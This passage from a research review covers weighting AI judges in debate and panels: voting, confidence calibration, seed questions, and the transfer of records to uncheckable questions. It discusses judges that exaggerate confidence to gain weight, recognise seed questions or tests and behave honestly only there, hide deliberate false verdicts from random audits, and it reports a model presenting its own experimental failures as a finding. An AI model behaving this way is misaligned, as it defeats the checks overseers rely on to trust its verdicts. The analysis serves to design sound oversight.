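Voting did better than discussion on both models, and longer discussions generally did worse than short ones. For Qwen, however, the whole gap came from a set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the best discussion 84%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and the form of discussion with the best overall result averaged 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led by more than two points when the arithmetic problems were excluded.

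Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why discussion might not help. They represent a model's belief as counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose a model has a count of six for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round it sees five answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. If all the models started with the same belief, three of the five answers will be right on average, which brings the counts to nine and six, still 60% for the right answer. In any one discussion the belief may drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but its expected value never changes, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

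This theorem assumes that models count one another's answers without checking the reasons for them. It therefore leaves out the chance to notice that an argument is wrong, which debate is supposed to provide. In the same paper, giving correct answers more influence improved the discussions. The theorem explains well why conformity doesn't help, but we can learn little from it about a judge who checks a critic's claims.

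Conformity is a problem among AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief and others a true one, then had panels of three read each debate and discuss it. When one judge disagreed with the other two, it gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, even though the judges with true beliefs were more confident. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five models from 58.3% to 64.3%, so a mix of models may protect against conformity, though these judges also had different personas.

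### Weighting the votes by confidence

*ReConcile* (2023) introduced a popular way to count votes after a discussion. If model $i$ states confidence $c_i$, the total for each answer $y$ is

$$T(y)=\sum_{i\ \text{votes for}\ y} w(c_i),$$

and the answer with the largest total wins. The function $w$ adjusts the stated confidence, because models tend to state too much of it. This weighted vote did better than a majority vote or taking the most confident model's answer. But according to Lin and Hooi, *ReConcile* applies a fixed adjustment and overlooks differences in reliability between models. If one model is right 90% of the time when it says 90%, and another only 60% of the time, their votes would count equally.

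Lin and Hooi corrected this by recalibrating the models' confidence on labelled questions before the discussions. Each of the two models could then see the other's corrected confidence, and the more confident model gave the final answer. They tested several kinds of correction, and the most dependable was Platt scaling, which uses a curve with two constants.

Their clearest result came from GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, with confidence measured from the probabilities the models gave to the words of their answers:

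| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model was more confident, first answers | 60.8% | 66.8% |
| Correct model was more confident, after one round | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Final accuracy | 80.1% | 83.5% |

The first two rows cover questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. After one round of discussion, the wrong model had the higher uncorrected confidence in 72 of 99 such cases, so trusting the more confident model would have been worse than choosing at random. The correction made less difference when the models stated their confidence in words, raising accuracy from 82.9% to 83.4%, and it slightly lowered accuracy on some mathematics problems.

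Discussion without confidence scores reached 80.5%. With only two models, every disagreement is a tie, and Lin and Hooi broke ties at random when there were no confidence scores. Some of the improvement over that 80.5% could therefore come from better tie-breaking, but not all of it, because each model's own final answers also improved, from about 80% to about 83%.

The evidence for raw confidence weights is weaker. In the human groups that Carro and colleagues studied, these weights raised accuracy by less than three percentage points over a plain vote. The reported percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean the weights produced only two more correct decisions. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62.1% accuracy with confidence weights and 56.3% with a plain vote, but debate did not significantly improve either result.

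A strong judge may do about as well alone as in a team. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time. When models discussed the answers, no group did better than its strongest member.

### Probabilities inside the debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives probabilities a different role. It starts from recursive debate, in which debater A breaks a hard question into smaller ones and answers each. Debater B disputes one answer, A breaks that question down further, and the debate continues until a judge can check what is left. A dishonest debater can defeat this method with an obfuscated argument, in which one answer is wrong but neither side can work out which.

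Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime. A divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. B can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but finding a range that contains a factor might take any computer too long. If B has to choose a range to dispute, it will probably choose one that doesn't contain a factor and lose the debate.

In prover-estimator debate, B is the estimator and gives a probability for each of A's answers. B can indicate that one of the 100 answers is probably wrong, without identifying it, by giving each a probability of 99%. A, the prover, then has to choose a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. A can't locate the factor either, so it cannot reliably find a probability worth disputing. If A obfuscates again in the next round, B's probability will be off by at most $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the number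 of smaller questions. With 100 questions that is 0.0001, and errors of that size would total at most 0.01.

The aim is for an honest debater to win without needing far more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. In Cooke's classical model, experts earn weight when their probabilities match the facts on seed questions, whereas here B's probabilities only have to be good enough that A can't find a mistake in them. This makes the method attractive where no answers are available, but it provides no track record for weighting one debate against another.

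### The missing test

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that weights debate verdicts by performance on seed questions. The closest work, by Lin and Hooi, corrects the confidence of models that discuss and answer questions themselves, without a separate judge. Elasky and colleagues suggest using questions with known answers to test whether a critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They would use the results to decide whether to hold a debate, which is a form of selection.

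The public data from Carro and colleagues could support a first test. An analyst could set the judges' weights using the debates on some topics and compare weighted and equal votes on the others. With 100 questions on ten topics, the test could detect only large effects. For example, distinguishing a procedure that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time takes about 1,100 debates per procedure if the two are tested on different questions, and fewer if they are tested on the same ones.

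## How the weights can be gamed

The experiments so far assumed that the judges answered honestly. But when a judge's weight depends on its record on seed questions, it can gain influence by giving whatever answers earn the most weight, and those aren't always its honest ones. A developer who wants a model to have more influence has a reason to make it answer this way.

### What the classical model rewards

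The Brier and log scores are strictly proper on each question. The classical model's guarantee is weaker because it scores a whole set of seeds at once. According to Nane and Cooke, its score, accuracy times information with a cut-off, is only asymptotically strictly proper. Honest probabilities give the best expected score as the number of seeds grows without limit, provided the expert regards the seeds as independent.

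When there are few seeds, an expert can gain by slightly exaggerating their confidence. Suppose an expert's beliefs follow a normal distribution and their honest 90% interval covers 30 units of a 100-unit range. On ten seeds, honest answers have an expected accuracy score of 0.44 and an information score of 0.79, for a product of 0.35. If the expert instead labels 85% intervals as 90% intervals, accuracy falls to 0.41, but information rises to 0.91 and the product rises to 0.37. On 100 seeds, the same exaggeration would lower the expected product by about a third, because there is then enough data to detect it. The amount of exaggeration that helps the expert shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds seeds.

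The guarantee also depends on the cut-off, because the information score has no upper limit. An expert could give intervals so narrow that all ten true values fell outside them. The accuracy score would then be below one in a billion, but in theory a high enough information score could make up for it. With a cut-off of, say, 0.05, the expert gets zero weight.

Clemen asked whether the method gives experts a reason to be honest about each variable. The calibration score alone does not, because it depends only on averages. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 40% on the other half. Saying 60% every day would be just as well calibrated as the honest forecasts. Only the information score, which is 0.11 for the honest forecasts and 0.02 for the constant one, gives the forecaster a reason to separate the two kinds of day.

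The quantile version has a worse problem. An expert who knows nothing about fisheries could answer 20 seed questions with ranges so wide or absurd that exactly one true value falls in each outer bin and nine in each middle bin. That gives a perfect accuracy score of 1, while a calibrated expert who answers honestly averages about 0.5 because of chance variation. The information score prevents this trick from working, because such ranges score close to zero on it.

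### Empty answers

In the yes-or-no version, a judge that always says 50% can be perfectly calibrated, but it gets no weight because its information score is zero. This protection fails when the seeds are unbalanced. If 80% of the claims are true, a judge that says 80% to every one is also perfectly calibrated, and it gets an information score of 0.19 because the analyst measures information against a 50–50 background. A judge that reads the claims might have an information score of 0.40 but an accuracy score of 0.01 due to mild overconfidence on many seeds. The judge that always says 80% would then get 98% of the weight.

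Log scores would rank these judges better, but a mild softmax would still give the empty judge a lot of influence. If the better judge's mean log score were −0.30, Zheng and Zhang's formula would give the empty judge, whose mean score is −0.50, 82% as much weight as the better one.

The analyst can measure information against the actual share of true claims, which brings the empty judge's score back to zero. When the task is to choose between two answers, an even simpler remedy is to put them in random order. A judge that ignores the answers is then right half the time on average, however it guesses, and can't look informative without taking a risk. If it claims 90% confidence in its guesses on 20 seeds, it needs at least 15 right to get an accuracy score above 0.05, and the chance of that is about 2%.

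### Passing a test without knowing anything

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to see each outcome before making the next forecast. It tracks how often rain follows each probability it uses, and adjusts if, for example, rain fell on 60% of the days when it forecast 40%. It also has to choose at random between neighbouring probabilities. Otherwise it would fail the test if it rained whenever the forecast was below 50% and stayed dry the rest of the time.

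Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that a broad class of tests, not just calibration, can be gamed. His result covers any test that reaches its verdict after a fixed number of observations and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. However nature draws the outcomes, forecasting the true probabilities will pass, say, 95% of the time. The minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster who knows nothing has a single randomised strategy that passes about 95% of the time against every possible sequence of outcomes.

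Later work found two ways to catch ignorant experts. One is to require more information from the expert. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that there are tests an ignorant expert can't pass, but they must use predictions about what would follow from data nobody has seen yet. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test, in which the expert must provide much more than a list of probabilities. The other way is to limit what the expert may claim. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2006) finds that mild restrictions on the permitted theories are enough to expose false experts, even with limited data.

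For seeds fixed in advance, Foster and Vohra's theorem hardly matters, because the judge answers every question before it learns any outcome. Sandroni's theorem is harder to avoid, because the same game can take place in a single round, with one announcement that covers all the seeds. But it covers only tests that pass experts who know the truth, so it doesn't apply to the classical model, whose test treats the seeds as independent. Calleo's simulations showed that this test fails some experts who know the truth when the seeds are dependent. For example, suppose a judge receives 100 claims that are either all true or all false and has no idea which. Any probabilities it states one claim at a time will look badly calibrated in at least one of the two cases.

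The theorems matter more for a running record, because a judge that learns the results as they come in could keep itself calibrated without understanding the questions. Comparing judges gives some protection, as Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008. If one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a test that compares the probabilities each gave to the actual outcomes can identify that expert, unless the two sets of forecasts are nearly the same. This is another reason to prefer log scores to a calibration p-value for judges that get feedback.

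### Competing for weight

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a judge maximizes its expected score by reporting its probabilities honestly, but honest reporting may not maximize its chance of outscoring other judges.

Suppose two judges both believe that a claim is 70% likely to be true, and the one with the better score gets all the weight. If both say 70%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one says 71% instead, it wins whenever the claim is true, which is 70% of the time. The other judge then has a reason to say 72%, and so on until both say 100% and the panel reports certainty about a claim that each judge thinks is only 70% likely. Neither judge gains by switching to a lower number, because it would then win only when the claim is false, which is 30% of the time.

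More seeds don't necessarily help. If the two judges would give identical answers to 1,000 seeds, one can answer 999 honestly, exaggerate slightly on the last, and still win 70% of the time. This case is more plausible for AI judges than for people, since two copies of a model may well give the same probabilities.

Judges with different beliefs also have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and a rival says 90%. If the first forecaster answers honestly, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. It could instead win if the event happens by saying anything above 90%. The paper proves that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best choice.

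Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the website Kaggle to predict college basketball games, said he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Most forecasters presumably care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, modelled people with both motives and found that they should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1. They also show how a decision-maker can correct for this exaggeration. However, Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model in which a plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a plain average of honest ones, because averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle. They add that better methods of combining forecasts can use honest reports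 and sharpen the average deliberately.

The classical model comes close to such a contest whenever the optimised cut-off gives one expert all the weight. Its theoretical guarantee covers an expert's own score but not the expert's share of the weight.

Sharing the weight in proportion to the scores reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't quite remove it. Suppose a judge believes a claim is 70% likely, its rival says 90%, and each gets weight in proportion to one minus its Brier score. The first judge maximises its expected share by saying about 66%. If the claim is false, the rival scores badly, so improving its own score raises the first judge's share by more than it would if the claim were true. Saying 66% instead of 70% raises its expected share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The gain also shrinks as the number of seeds grows, because a judge's average score over thousands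 of seeds is nearly certain to be close to its expected value, which honest reporting maximises.

### Rules that restore honesty, and what they cost

A judge's report affects its share here through both its own score and the total the analyst divides by. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) removes the second effect by giving each forecaster their own score minus the average score of everyone else. Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so each does best by maximising their own expected score, which under a strictly proper scoring rule means reporting honestly.

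Witkowski and colleagues turned this into a lottery for a single prize. With $n$ forecasters and a strictly proper score $R$ that lies between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\right).$$

These probabilities add up to one, so an analyst could skip the lottery and use them as weights, but they are almost equal. If one of ten judges has an average score of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.8, the best judge gets a weight of 11.0% and the others get 9.9% each. The paper proves that for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no method that rewards honest reporting picks the better forecaster more often than this one.

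A second version holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It will almost certainly pick the best forecaster if there are enough questions, but it may need many. If two judges' average scores differ by 0.05, the better one wins 56% of the time with ten questions and 95% of the time with about 1,100. Honesty is guaranteed only if judges believe that one question's outcome reveals nothing about the others. Both versions need a score with a lower limit, which rules out the log score.

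Wagering mechanisms, which Nicolas Lambert and others developed in 2008, let the shares drift further apart. Each judge stakes the weight it already has. If $w_i$ is judge $i$'s weight, its new weight after a seed is

$$w_i\left(1+R_i-\sum_j w_jR_j\right),$$

so judges that beat the weighted average gain from those that don't. A judge that scored 0.1 more than its nine rivals on every seed would go from 10% of the weight to 23% after ten seeds and 94% after 50. The guarantee covers only one seed at a time, and a judge that cares about its final share may still have a small reason to shade its answers. Lucky judges also build up weight in the early rounds. For AI judges with thousands of seeds, ordinary scores with moderately unequal weights are probably good enough, because the incentive to exaggerate is already weak. Giving everything to the top scorer is the rule to avoid.

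### Recognising the seeds

None of these rules helps if a judge can tell the seeds from the targets and is honest only on the seeds.

Companies that pay people online to label data faced this problem early. They hide questions with known answers among the real ones and drop workers who get them wrong. Research on crowdsourcing found that workers can identify many of these questions, especially when they share information, and can then pass the checks without doing the rest of the work properly.

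A language model may recognise a seed from training, because benchmark questions circulate online with their answers and end up in training data. When researchers wrote new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics questions, some models did noticeably worse on the new ones, though the strongest models at the time did about as well on both.

Even a modest leak can distort the weights, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time on questions it hasn't seen, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the seeds. It will score 72% on the seeds, which gives it a log-odds weight of 0.94 instead of 0.41. It would outrank a judge that has memorised none of the answers and is right 70% of the time, whose weight is 0.85.

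Recent models also often write, in their reasoning before answering, that they are probably being tested. Experiments in 2025 found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance. A model that notices a test won't necessarily change its answers, and for most judging tasks noticing may make no difference. But this ability removes the main reason to think that a model couldn't treat seeds differently.

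### Defences

The best protection against memorised answers is to use seeds whose answers didn't exist when the model was trained. For human experts, Hanea and Nane similarly consider the best seeds to be predictions in the experts' own field, such as figures from an official report due out the following month. They expect experts to recognise some seeds about the past, while predictions may not stand out from the target questions. They also advise having remote experts answer seeds about the past in a live session with the facilitator, which isn't needed for predictions. An AI judge with a search engine could likewise look up the answers, so the analyst should collect its predictions before the results come out.

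By the time results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model. A compromise is to keep the old seeds and check them with a smaller fresh set. For the judge that scored 72% with the help of leaked answers but is really right 60% of the time, about 90 fresh seeds would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

A judge may still be able to recognize fresh seeds as seeds. Exam questions with tidy answers, for example, are easy to tell apart from a customer's half-finished program or a long report with missing data. Ideally the analyst draws the seeds from the same source as the targets, words them the same way and mixes the two at random, which Hanea and Nane describe as one way to arrange a questionnaire. The analyst can also ask another model to sort the seeds from the targets. If that model does much better than chance, a judge could probably tell them apart too.

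Random checks need no disguise. The judge answers all the target questions, and the analyst then picks some at random and pays specialists to find the true answers. The judge cannot tell which questions will be checked, because the analyst picks them afterwards, and random selection makes them a fair sample of the targets. This is the strongest of these defences where it is possible, but it can only use targets that someone can check.

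Checking a random sample of verdicts is much better at measuring average accuracy than at catching rare misconduct. Suppose a judge deliberately gives 50 false verdicts on 10,000 target questions, and the analyst checks a random 2% of them. The sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of the 50. But if the judge also makes honest mistakes on 20% of questions, the sample will contain about 40 of those, and a deliberate error won't stand out among them.

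A different kind of check tests whether a judge acts on the probabilities it states. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout) 200 cases from each of four medical tasks. In one conversation the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate one it saw the same evidence and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

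If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about a patient, its diagnosis should not help predict whether the patient is ill. For example, a model might give a group of patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnose it in some of them and rule it out in the others. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often, the model had information that it left out of its 30%.

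All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. The failures were mostly small. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The only clear failure was Llama's on the task about children with fever.

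An analyst could use the same method on AI judges, for example by asking a judge in a separate conversation whether to accept an answer, reject it or send it to a person. Checking that these choices shift with the judge's stated probabilities works on target questions as well as seed questions, because it doesn't require the true answers, though the first test does. Neither test would catch a judge that lies consistently. Yamin and colleagues say that a sophisticated enough model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass, and that a model giving random probabilities and making random choices would pass the first test.

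### Wanting weight and being trained for high scores

The theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecaster wants something, such as money, a prize or influence. This may not be true of a language model answering a question. Yamin and colleagues told four models that their answers would incur a squared-error penalty, which is strictly proper. For three of them, the stated probabilities moved about as much as when the researchers just repeated the original question. We would expect this if the models ignored the incentive, but an honest model would also have no reason to change its answer.

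Training can produce the same distortions without any such motive. If a developer keeps whichever version of a model scores best, and the score rewards exaggeration, that version will exaggerate. Selection inflates the record even when the scoring rule is sound and the developer is honest. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a judge on the same 200 seeds, and each version's true accuracy is 80%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 85% on average.

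A habit that came from training should mostly show up on both seed and target questions, so fresh seeds will measure it and recalibration can correct much of it. A judge that actively seeks weight calls for a different remedy, because it could behave well on every question it thinks is a seed. Its seed record would then be evidence only of how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

Telling them apart is difficult, partly because there are cases in between. A model trained heavily on graded exercises might answer exam-like questions more carefully than other questions, without any aim beyond answering the question. An analyst can ask the judge the same questions with and without a statement that the answers will affect its weight, and compare the results. If the answers change, the seed record is unreliable whatever the cause. If they don't, the prospect of gaining or losing weight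 may not affect the judge's answers, or the judge may not have treated the statement as true.

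## Whether a record on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

Even a judge that answers every question honestly may be much less reliable on the targets than on the seeds. Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time on seeds and 60% on targets, while judge B is right 80% of the time on both. Log-odds weights based on the seeds are 2.20 for A and 1.39 for B, so the panel follows A whenever the two disagree and is right on 60% of the targets. Following B would have given 80%, and tossing a coin for each disagreement would have given 70%. The panel would also be overconfident. If the judges err independently, the weights imply that A has a 69% chance of being right when B disagrees, but on the targets the figure is only 27%.

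The weights can help even if the judges are less accurate on the targets than on the seeds. If A's accuracy fell to 75% and B's to 65%, it would still be right to side with A when they disagree. A good verdict only requires the order of the judges and the rough size of the gaps between them to carry over, but for a trustworthy probability, the accuracies themselves have to carry over.

An analyst who isn't sure how accurate A will be can work out how much doubt to tolerate. If B will be right on 80% of the targets and A on either 90% or 60%, following A is better on average only if the probability that A's accuracy is 90% is above two thirds.

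Comparing the judges' answers on the targets helps only a little. A and B would disagree on 26% of the seeds and 44% of the targets, so the analyst could tell that something had changed. But they would also disagree on 44% of the targets if A had stayed at 90% accuracy and B had fallen to 57.5%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that, without labels from the new subject, no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities there unless the analyst assumes something about how the judge's scores relate to the truth. For example, a judge might give the same score to every answer in two subjects that look identical to the analyst, even though 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Any probability the analyst reports for both subjects will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

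### Human experts and distant risks

The usual advice for human panels is to use seed questions that closely resemble the target questions, because skill often doesn't carry over even between neighbouring subjects. For example, many of the economists who improved the crowd's inflation forecasts made its growth forecasts worse.

Few panels have had their targets tested directly, since analysts tend to consult experts when the answers are unavailable. Some answers do become available later. The Great Lakes specialists forecast in 2006 what the fisheries would be like in 2025, so official figures could now provide a small but direct test of their weights. The earliest targets in the 2019 ice-sheet study are for 2050.

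The best evidence on distant questions comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) answered 172 questions. Some were about the next few years and others about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the short-run questions now have answers. People's accuracy on these was almost uncorrelated with their views on any of the long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

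This result leaves open whether short-run skill carries over, because nobody knows the true long-run risks. If the true risk were near the middle of the group's estimates, the better forecasters would cluster around it and the correlation would still be zero. It would be more useful to check whether the accurate forecasters agree with each other more than the others do. But the result means that weights based on all 38 questions would hardly change the group's average estimate.

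Weights based on only some of the questions could change it a lot. Four of the resolved questions asked about AI progress, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| | MATH benchmark | MMLU benchmark | QuALITY benchmark | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 21.4% | 25% | 43.5% | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters | 9.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% | 2.3% |

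The mean log scores are −1.55 for the specialists and −2.60 for the superforecasters. Under the mild softmax that Zheng and Zhang used, the specialists would get 2.8 times as much weight as the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were also more pessimistic about the long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. An analyst who used only the AI seed questions would therefore get a higher estimate of the risk from AI than one who used all 38.

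The AI questions are weak evidence, even though they look more relevant. All four reflected the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, so together they may provide little more evidence than one independent seed question. Someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress can also misjudge its dangers.

On the full set of questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Weighting by performance would give that rule more influence than most of the people, even though the rule would put the chance of any unprecedented catastrophe at zero. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described the subject as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The next group of questions resolves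 in 2030.

### When the subject changes

Researchers can test AI judges on many subjects in a day, so there is much more evidence on how the judges' performance varies. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models' scores for answers with human scores. The table shows the correlations.

| Type of task | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
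| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

An analyst who used mathematics questions as seeds would give nearly all the weight to Qwen, which was much worse than LLaMA at judging whether an answer followed instructions. Factual questions are the easiest seeds to write, and both models did best on them. But the analyst couldn't have told from either model's factual record that its writing scores bore little relation to people's. Repeating the test wouldn't have revealed this either, because LLaMA gave the same score on 97.3% of repeated evaluations.

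Setting separate weights for each subject, as in Zheng and Zhang's experiments, avoids this problem only where the subject has seeds. If an analyst has seeds in several subjects but not in the target question's subject, the closest available test is to set the weights using all but one of those subjects and score the panel on the one left out. If the weights regularly fail this test, they are unlikely to work on an even more remote subject.

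Recalibration is also risky when the subject changes. Afrin and Shihab fitted curves that corrected judges' stated probabilities in one subject, then applied them to another. They used 13 judges, mostly small, and eight subjects, including school mathematics, summaries and computer code. Platt scaling fitted on the old subject did harm in 34% of transfers, while temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labels from the new subject did harm in 9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Platt scaling has an extra constant to fit. Still, a few labels from the new subject seem to be more useful than a larger number from the old one.

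A judge's task accuracy is not a reliable sign that a correction is about to fail. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of 0.25 between how badly calibration transferred and the difference between the two subjects in the share of correct answers. The confidence interval included zero, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. They also prove that the same difference in accuracy can accompany very different transfer results. For example, a judge might assign a probability of 25% to half the answers and 75% to the other half, and be perfectly calibrated. In a new subject, the answers it rates at 25% could be right 75% of the time and the others 25% of the time. Half the answers are correct in both subjects, but in the new one every stated probability is off by 50 points.

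Another approach is to give more weight to seeds that resemble the targets. Afrin and Shihab show that this can recover the judge's expected score on the targets exactly, but only if a given question and answer are equally likely to be correct in both sets and every kind of target also occurs among the seeds. The second condition is harder to meet for uncheckable questions, because if a kind of question has never had a known answer, there are no seeds of that kind.

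### When the questions get harder

A rule set on questions of one difficulty can fail on questions of another, even within one type of task. *SCOPE* (2026) lets a judge abstain when it is unsure which of two answers is better, and sets the threshold for abstaining so that no more than 10% of the verdicts it does give should be wrong. Thresholds set on one benchmark worked on others of similar difficulty. With a threshold set on an easy benchmark, the judge got up to 20% of its verdicts wrong on a harder one. With a threshold set on a harder benchmark, it got only 3.5% to 6.7% wrong on an easier one, so it was abstaining more than it needed to.

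Uncheckable questions are often harder than checkable ones, so the first kind of error is more likely. Li's recalibration curves had the same weakness.

### Training models to know when they are right

A developer can also train a model to state better probabilities and hope that the improvement carries over. Early results were mixed. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were fairly well calibrated on suitably worded questions. They also trained models to predict whether the models themselves would know an answer. On new kinds of task, these predictions were still partly useful but less well calibrated.

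Calibration carries over better with more recent methods. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after working on mathematics problems, and their calibration also improved on difficult science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA). *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate companion to estimate a model's confidence. The companion remained useful on versions of the model from other stages of training, although larger changes to the model could make the companion less accurate.

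These results are encouraging because mathematics and trivia have little in common. But all these test questions have short answers that someone can mark right or wrong. A model may have learned to detect when it is guessing at a fact or has lost track of a calculation, but these skills would not necessarily help it judge a research plan.

Some calibration faults seem to carry over from one subject to another. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. Models that often answered yes on one benchmark tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. A correction for general overconfidence may therefore work in a new subject.

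Moran and Whiting found much less evidence that models can predict their own strengths. After allowing for differences in the models' overall performance, they found that when one model predicted it could answer a question and another predicted it couldn't, the first was hardly more likely to do better. The predictions mostly seemed to reflect a shared estimate of which questions were hard for any model. The apparent exception was mathematics, where the reasoning models were solving the problems before they replied. Asking each judge how well it expects to do on the targets is therefore a poor substitute for a record when an analyst has no seeds. An AI judge has more to go on when it states its confidence after examining an answer, but this study deliberately excluded that case.

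### Benchmarks and real work

Many useful tasks fall between checkable and uncheckable because they have no answer key, but a specialist with enough time can grade the work. Epoch AI, a research group, graded work on tasks its employees perform, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and compared the grades with an index it calculates from many benchmarks.

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were close on the index and level on the grades. Their index scores were 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and both met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November their successors again roughly tied on the index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra's average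 grade was 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2's. Weights based on the index would have been about the same for both models.

Other measures rank them differently again. GPT-6 Astra led the October models on mathematics benchmarks by enough to set a record, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested the November models on 206 tasks that they had prepared with specialist companies in fields such as law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, so two attempts to measure professional work, published within weeks of each other, ranked different models first. The 17-point gap may be due as much to Epoch's tasks and standards as to the models.

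The kinds of mistakes models make are more informative than their ranking. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the reply length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A seed question would probably not reveal this weakness, because whoever writes the question has already designed the experiment. Hong also found in November that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a more serious fault in a judge than in an assistant.

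### Substitutes for a direct test

Nobody can score a judge on questions without known answers, so researchers test judges in similar situations where the answers are known. One option is to set the weights on easy questions and test them on hard questions whose answers the analyst also has. Using several levels of difficulty shows how each judge's accuracy changes as questions get harder. Suppose judge A is right on 96%, 88% and 71% of the easy, medium and hard seeds, while judge B is right on 86%, 83% and 80%. A has the better average, but B is the safer choice for targets that are harder than any of the seeds. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that measures difficulty on a continuous scale, which should make such trends easier to see. But even the hardest seed is a question someone has answered, and the trend could change beyond that point.

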